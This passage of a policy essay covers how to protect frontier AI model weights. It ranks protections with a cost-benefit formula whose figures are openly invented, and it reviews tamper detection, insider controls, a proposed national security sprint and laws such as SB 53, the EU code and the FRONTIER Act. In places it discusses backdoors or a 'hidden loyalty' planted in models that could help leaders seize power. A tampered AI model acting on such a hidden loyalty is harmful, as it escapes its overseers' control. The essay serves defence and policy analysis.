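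The experts' judgement is still a good enough reason for a company to prepare for a serious attempt by a state before 2030. Preparation takes years, and the experts' view fits the reviews of companies' defences and the long history of state spying. But their judgement is not good enough to support a particular date or a precise probability.

The polls and markets also cover only the theft itself, not how much it would raise the chance of an existential catastrophe, which was by far the most uncertain number in the earlier worked example. A better survey would have separate questions about theft, the thief's ability to run the model, and the harm that would follow. Its respondents would include people who think a leak might make the world safer.

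## What to protect first

Companies and governments have to choose what to protect before anyone knows how likely a theft is or how much harm it would do. They can still compare their options, because some protections are worth having under a wider range of guesses about both than others are.

### A rule for ranking protections

Net benefit = (H × P × R) − D

- *H* is the rise in the chance of an existential catastrophe if someone takes or alters the asset.
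- *P* is the chance that someone does so without the new protection.
- *R* is the share of that chance that the protection removes.
- *D* is the risk that the protection adds by delaying safety research or other defensive work.

Dividing each protection's net benefit by its financial cost shows which one buys the most safety per dollar. The rule ranks protections rather than assets because spending on a dangerous asset that nobody can protect is a poor use of money.

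All the numbers in the next table are invented and cover five years. The harm from stolen weights matches the earlier worked example, in which a thief had a 50% chance of being able to run the model and would then add 3 percentage points to the risk.

| Protection | H (points) | P | R | D (points) | Net benefit (points) | Cost | Net benefit per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: storage built to resist states | 1.5 | 30% | 50% | 0.05 | 0.175 | $2 billion | 0.09 |
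| Algorithmic insights: sealed research teams | 0.4 | 70% | 20% | 0.06 | −0.004 | $1 billion | None |
| Tampering: records of every change, checked by outsiders | 4 | 5% | 40% | 0.01 | 0.070 | $300 million | 0.23 |
| New pathogen data: controlled access | 0.5 | 20% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.040 | $50 million | 0.80 |

Controlling pathogen data does the most good per dollar, so a charity with $50 million should start there. Protecting model weights does the most good in total. A developer that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on computing could afford all three protections that have a positive benefit, so it should worry more about delay than about money.

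Sealing research teams is slightly harmful on these estimates, but a lighter measure might not be. Suppose the company only checks conference talks in advance and keeps technical discussions off personal accounts, and that this gives half the protection of sealed teams with a twelfth of the delay. If it removes 10% of the chance of a leak and adds 0.005 points of risk through delay, the net benefit is 0.023 points.

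A protection is worth less when another already covers the same risk. If two measures each halve the chance of theft, together they cut it by 75%, so the second is worth only half as much as the first. A company should therefore recalculate the value of the remaining measures each time it adopts one.

### How the order changes with expectations

The next table recalculates the net benefits, in percentage points, for people with different views about the future.

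| Protection | Starting case | Short timelines | Long timelines | Fear of concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.175 | 0.040 | −0.020 | −0.020 |
| Algorithmic insights | −0.004 | 0.052 | −0.046 | −0.060 |
| Tampering | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.010 | 0.150 |
| Pathogen data | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

The short-timelines column assumes that dangerous AI systems are about two years away. Secure buildings and chips would mostly arrive too late, so *R* for weights falls to 20%. The dangerous systems would use today's methods directly, so the harm from stolen insights doubles. Lost research time might also matter more, and if *D* doubles as well, protecting weights and insights becomes slightly harmful, while protecting against tampering is still worth 0.060 points.

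If timelines are long, at 15 years or more, today's models will be obsolete and today's methods widely known before the danger arrives. The harm falls to 0.2 points for weights, 0.1 for insights and 1 for tampering. Long timelines are therefore a reason to spend less on guarding current models and to fund slow projects such as secure chips, which would be ready in time.

Someone who fears concentrated power more than theft may think some thefts would usefully break up a monopoly. In the last column, which reflects this view, the harm from stolen weights falls to 0.2 points and the harm from stolen insights falls to zero. The harm from tampering doubles, because leaders could use a hidden loyalty to seize power. The benefit of tamper detection then depends on outsiders running the checks, since such leaders could disable any checks they ran themselves.

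Different numbers would change the order. But as long as a theft would do some harm, a protection can't do more damage than the delay it causes. Measures that hardly slow research are therefore safe choices even for people who are very unsure about the other numbers.

### Measures that help on almost every view

Basic controls come first because the failures they prevent are ordinary. Bloomfield's career review describes how Russian hackers got into the email of John Podesta, chair of Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, after he received a forged warning to change his password. A campaign aide recognised the forgery but told a colleague that it was "legitimate", later explaining that he had meant to type "illegitimate". A login that also required a physical security key would probably have kept the hackers out despite the typo.

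Basic controls have few opponents, because even people who want to break up an AI monopoly rarely want criminals to do it. But these controls can still fail if nobody tests them. Bloomfield warns that many organisations have security teams mainly to satisfy compliance rules, which often leads to "security theatre".

Insider safeguards should stop any one person from copying or changing the weights. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo recommends hardening every route to the weights, including those that staff use, against theft and against changes made by one person alone. This restrains spies and angry employees. It can also restrain a chief executive if some of the people who approve changes don't answer to that executive. The main danger is that a company will use its monitoring of insiders to find employees who talk to regulators, so it should log access to the weights and leave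 staff free to report safety problems.

Tamper detection can start with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so a company can check that the model it is running is the one it approved. The fingerprint can't detect poisoned data that entered before approval, so the company still has to trace its data and examine the finished model.

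Moving to post-quantum encryption, starting with systems that carry long-lived secrets, takes engineers' time but hardly slows AI research. It also gives nobody new power over others.

This list could also include controlled access to new pathogen data, if the rules cover very little data and lift automatically in an outbreak. Without those limits, many biologists would reasonably object.

### Measures that divide people

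SL5 facilities are a good investment for someone who thinks a hostile state would use a stolen model far more dangerously than its developer would. People who distrust the developer, however, may object that nobody outside can examine the models kept there.

Nevo proposes a compromise he calls "optionality", in which the United States builds the tools for SL5 without deciding in advance to use them all. Suppose SL5 takes three years to prepare and the country learns only one year ahead that it needs SL5. A developer that had not prepared would be exposed for two years. If the chance of theft were 20% a year, the model would have a 36% chance of being stolen in that time. Preparing early removes most of that exposure and slows research little in the meantime.

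Building a sealed data centre could also make officials more likely to move a company's best model there in a crisis, whether or not that is wise, because the move would be easier. People who fear concentrated power should therefore want rules in place before construction starts that govern who can order such a move and who can inspect the facility afterwards.

Compartmenting research is harder to justify. It is probably worthwhile only for the rare insight that makes a dangerous ability much easier to build, and it can keep safety researchers from learning how their colleagues trained a model.

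State control of laboratories would make thorough vetting easier, but it would also concentrate power in the government. The evidence on theft doesn't show whether theft or concentrated power is the greater danger. At the least, a state-run laboratory would need inspectors who don't work for the officials in charge of it.

People who expect the best spies to steal models despite any defense may prefer to prepare for the aftermath. Anthropic (2026) recommends that governments invest in disease surveillance, stockpiles and stronger infrastructure, which would reduce the harm from a biological attack or cyberattack whether the attackers used a stolen model, an open-weight model or any other. These investments would do much less against a model with a hidden loyalty or a regime that uses AI to entrench itself.

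### Nevo's sprint and who should pay for it

Nevo gives two reasons why companies will not buy enough security on their own. First, much of the harm from a breach falls on people outside the company. If a foreign state plants a backdoor to use in a future war, for example, the company's peacetime profits don't suffer. Second, companies compete closely, so any company that spends heavily on security risks falling behind.

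His proposed national sprint would last two to three years. The White House's National Security Council and its science and technology office would coordinate the work in five areas:

| Area | Examples of the work | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Audit companies' code; rewrite insecure parts; make mathematical verification easier to use | NSA, CISA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency |
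| Hardware | Release government anti-tampering technology; develop secure chips; map suppliers | National Science Foundation, DARPA, Commerce Department |
| Staff | Develop background checks and controls on access | CISA, with defence counterintelligence and AI standards staff |
| Buildings | Study feasibility, build small prototypes, then build full data centres | Defence and Energy Departments, with companies |
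| Shared operations | Attack companies' defences every three months; share intelligence on threats | NSA, Cyber Command, CIA and other intelligence agencies |

The prototypes would run models but not train them from scratch. A developer that discovered only after training that a model was dangerous could move it to a prototype in an emergency. A prototype is a sensible first purchase because it would reveal design mistakes cheaply and be useful even if nobody built the larger sites.

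The full data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, and the government would own them. Nevo compares the arrangement to the Energy Department's national laboratories, which outside organisations run for the government.

The quarterly attacks would give companies testers with a spy agency's secret exploits, whom they can't hire themselves. Testers would also start with an employee's access to see how much damage a disloyal employee could do. The company would have to fix serious weaknesses quickly. But the attacks would also teach three powerful agencies how to break into every leading AI company. An independent body should therefore check that the agencies report what they find and delete any weights they obtain.

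Nevo's two reasons support making companies improve their security, but they don't show that taxpayers should pay. If a chemical plant endangers its neighbours, governments usually require the owner to make it safe. Developers should pay to protect their own weights, and a rule that applied to all of them would remove much of the competitive disadvantage. Public money is easier to justify for work that only a government can do, such as counterintelligence, and for research that every company can use. If the government wants SL5 data centres for its own models, it should pay for them, and companies that use them should pay rent.

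In biology, universities and small laboratories have no AI revenue to pay for secure computing, so the agencies that fund their research should cover the cost.

### What current and proposed laws require

California was the first of these jurisdictions to put the protection of weights into a law aimed specifically at advanced AI, though it let companies decide how strong the protection should be. The state enacted SB 53 in September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Its security duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. By the earlier rule of thumb, a trillion-weight model trained on 10 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold.

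These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from theft or alteration by insiders and outsiders. They may black out details that would help an attacker. The law does not require an outside audit, but it does protect employees responsible for safety if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities.

SB 53 requires developers to report stolen weights within 15 days, but only if the theft causes death or injury. Under that rule, a developer would not have to report that a foreign state had copied its model if nobody was hurt. This is the wrong condition for existential risk, because officials most need to know about a theft before the thief does any harm.

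The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but the AI Act is law. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can show they comply with the act in other ways. The code's security chapter applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most advanced ones. According to ASIS International, it requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity" for the models and the buildings and equipment around them, from development onwards, and covers threats from insiders. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the appropriate level of security depends on a stated "Security Goal". *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) adds that companies will often need to use at least the state of the art.

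Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI give the EU's AI Office a safety and security report before they put a model on the market. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls. The safety and security report is less useful for a model that the developer keeps for itself, because the report is due before a model goes on sale.

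The most detailed U.S. federal proposal is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would require large developers to publish a framework much like California's and hire an independent auditor every year. All developers of frontier models would have to report unauthorised access to weights within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, even if nobody was hurt.

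The yearly auditor would mainly check whether a company had followed its own framework, so a company could pass by promising little. To address this, the bill would have a new Commerce Department official set minimum requirements, which could include a level on RAND's scale. It would also require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions were adequate, with a report at least every six months.

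Auditors would get access to the company's systems and staff. The people who rated OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 reportedly lacked that access at Anthropic. To prevent auditors from leaking information, a company could make them work on its premises and forbid them to copy anything.

| Rule | Status | Who has the security duty | Deadline for reporting stolen weights | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
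| SB 53 | Enacted | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | 15 days, if the theft causes death or injury | State attorney general; fines up to $1 million per violation |
| EU code | Voluntary route to meeting the AI Act | Signatories with the most advanced general-purpose models | Five days for a serious breach | Reports to the AI Office; Commission can demand access or a recall |
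| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | 72 hours | Yearly audit; licensed verifiers for the largest; fines up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Anthropic's proposal | Company recommendation | Developers above 10²⁵ operations, with over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research | 15 days | Government agency, independent evaluators and penetration tests |

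Because the FRONTIER Act's fine is daily, a company that hid a theft for 90 days after the deadline could owe $90 million. In California it would owe at most $1 million for failing to report, and nothing if the theft had hurt nobody. But even $90 million is small compared with the billion dollars or more that SL5 might add to the cost of a data centre. Anthropic suggests fines that rise with a company's worldwide revenue, which would deter the largest companies better.

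Anthropic's proposal covers more assets than SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. Its penetration tests would include algorithmic secrets, and developers would have a channel for reporting distillation attacks to the government and each other. It would also require outside evaluators to protect any sensitive access they received. Anthropic has an interest in rules that bind its competitors and restrict copying of its models, but the requirements are still reasonable.

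Other federal bills would fill smaller gaps. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about stolen weights, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Cybersecurity Dive describes a bill that would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examine the protection of model weights.

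The American AI Security Act would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before release, whereas President Trump's executive order of June 2026 only invites companies to share models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* says the NSA would look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or weapons. Because this tests what the model can do, a dangerous model could go through the review while its weights sat on a badly protected server.

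None of the federal bills was law at the start of December 2026. The FRONTIER Act's original version would also stop states from setting their own rules on the same subjects. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53 and laws in New York and Illinois as examples. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes it uncertain what will pass.

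The biggest improvement Congress could make is to require AI developers to report any theft of model weights confidentially within days, and to have their security tested by someone with access to their systems. Neither step requires agreement about SL5. Laws aimed at AI developers won't cover most biological data, so health agencies and research funders need their own rules.

### The forecast of demand for specialists

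In 2019 Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated demand for security specialists in work on global catastrophic risks at about 3 to 15 people, mostly in AI. They thought demand would more likely than not exceed 25 within ten years. They considered demand for more than 75 "plausible" if AI projects grew and attacks on them became much more frequent and sophisticated.

The ten years end in 2029, but demand has very probably passed 25 roles already. Anthropic alone had a few dozen security staff by 2024, and it moved 150 product engineers to security work in August 2026. Those engineers account for 25 roles if one in six of them works on threats that could contribute to a global catastrophe, and 75 if half do.

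Nobody has published a count, and any count would depend on which jobs qualify. An engineer who protects customers' billing details at an AI company does security work but may do little to reduce existential risk. Zabel and Muehlhauser also had in mind experienced specialists who could plan for attacks by states, and a product engineer may need years to learn to do that. Their forecast of demand looks good, but it is less informative about whether companies have found the right people. There are no comparable figures for biosecurity.

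A reader of Bloomfield's review suggested that organisations might need only a few such specialists, to advise them on using ordinary contractors. Another participant described a company with altruistic aims that hired contractors to protect its mission, and they wrote a policy telling staff not to be the reason the company lost a sale. A good adviser could prevent that mistake at a small charity. A leading AI developer also needs permanent staff, because contractors with access to its systems are insiders too.

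A shortage of people could slow Nevo's sprint even if Congress paid for it. The NSA, CISA, chip makers and AI companies would all be hiring security experts in the same two or three years. In 2019 Zabel and Muehlhauser were hearing that the job market for security experts was a "seller's market", with top candidates earning six or seven figures. Governments should therefore begin with work that a small team can do for every company, such as shared tests and tools, and leave the large data centres until there are enough vetted people to run them.
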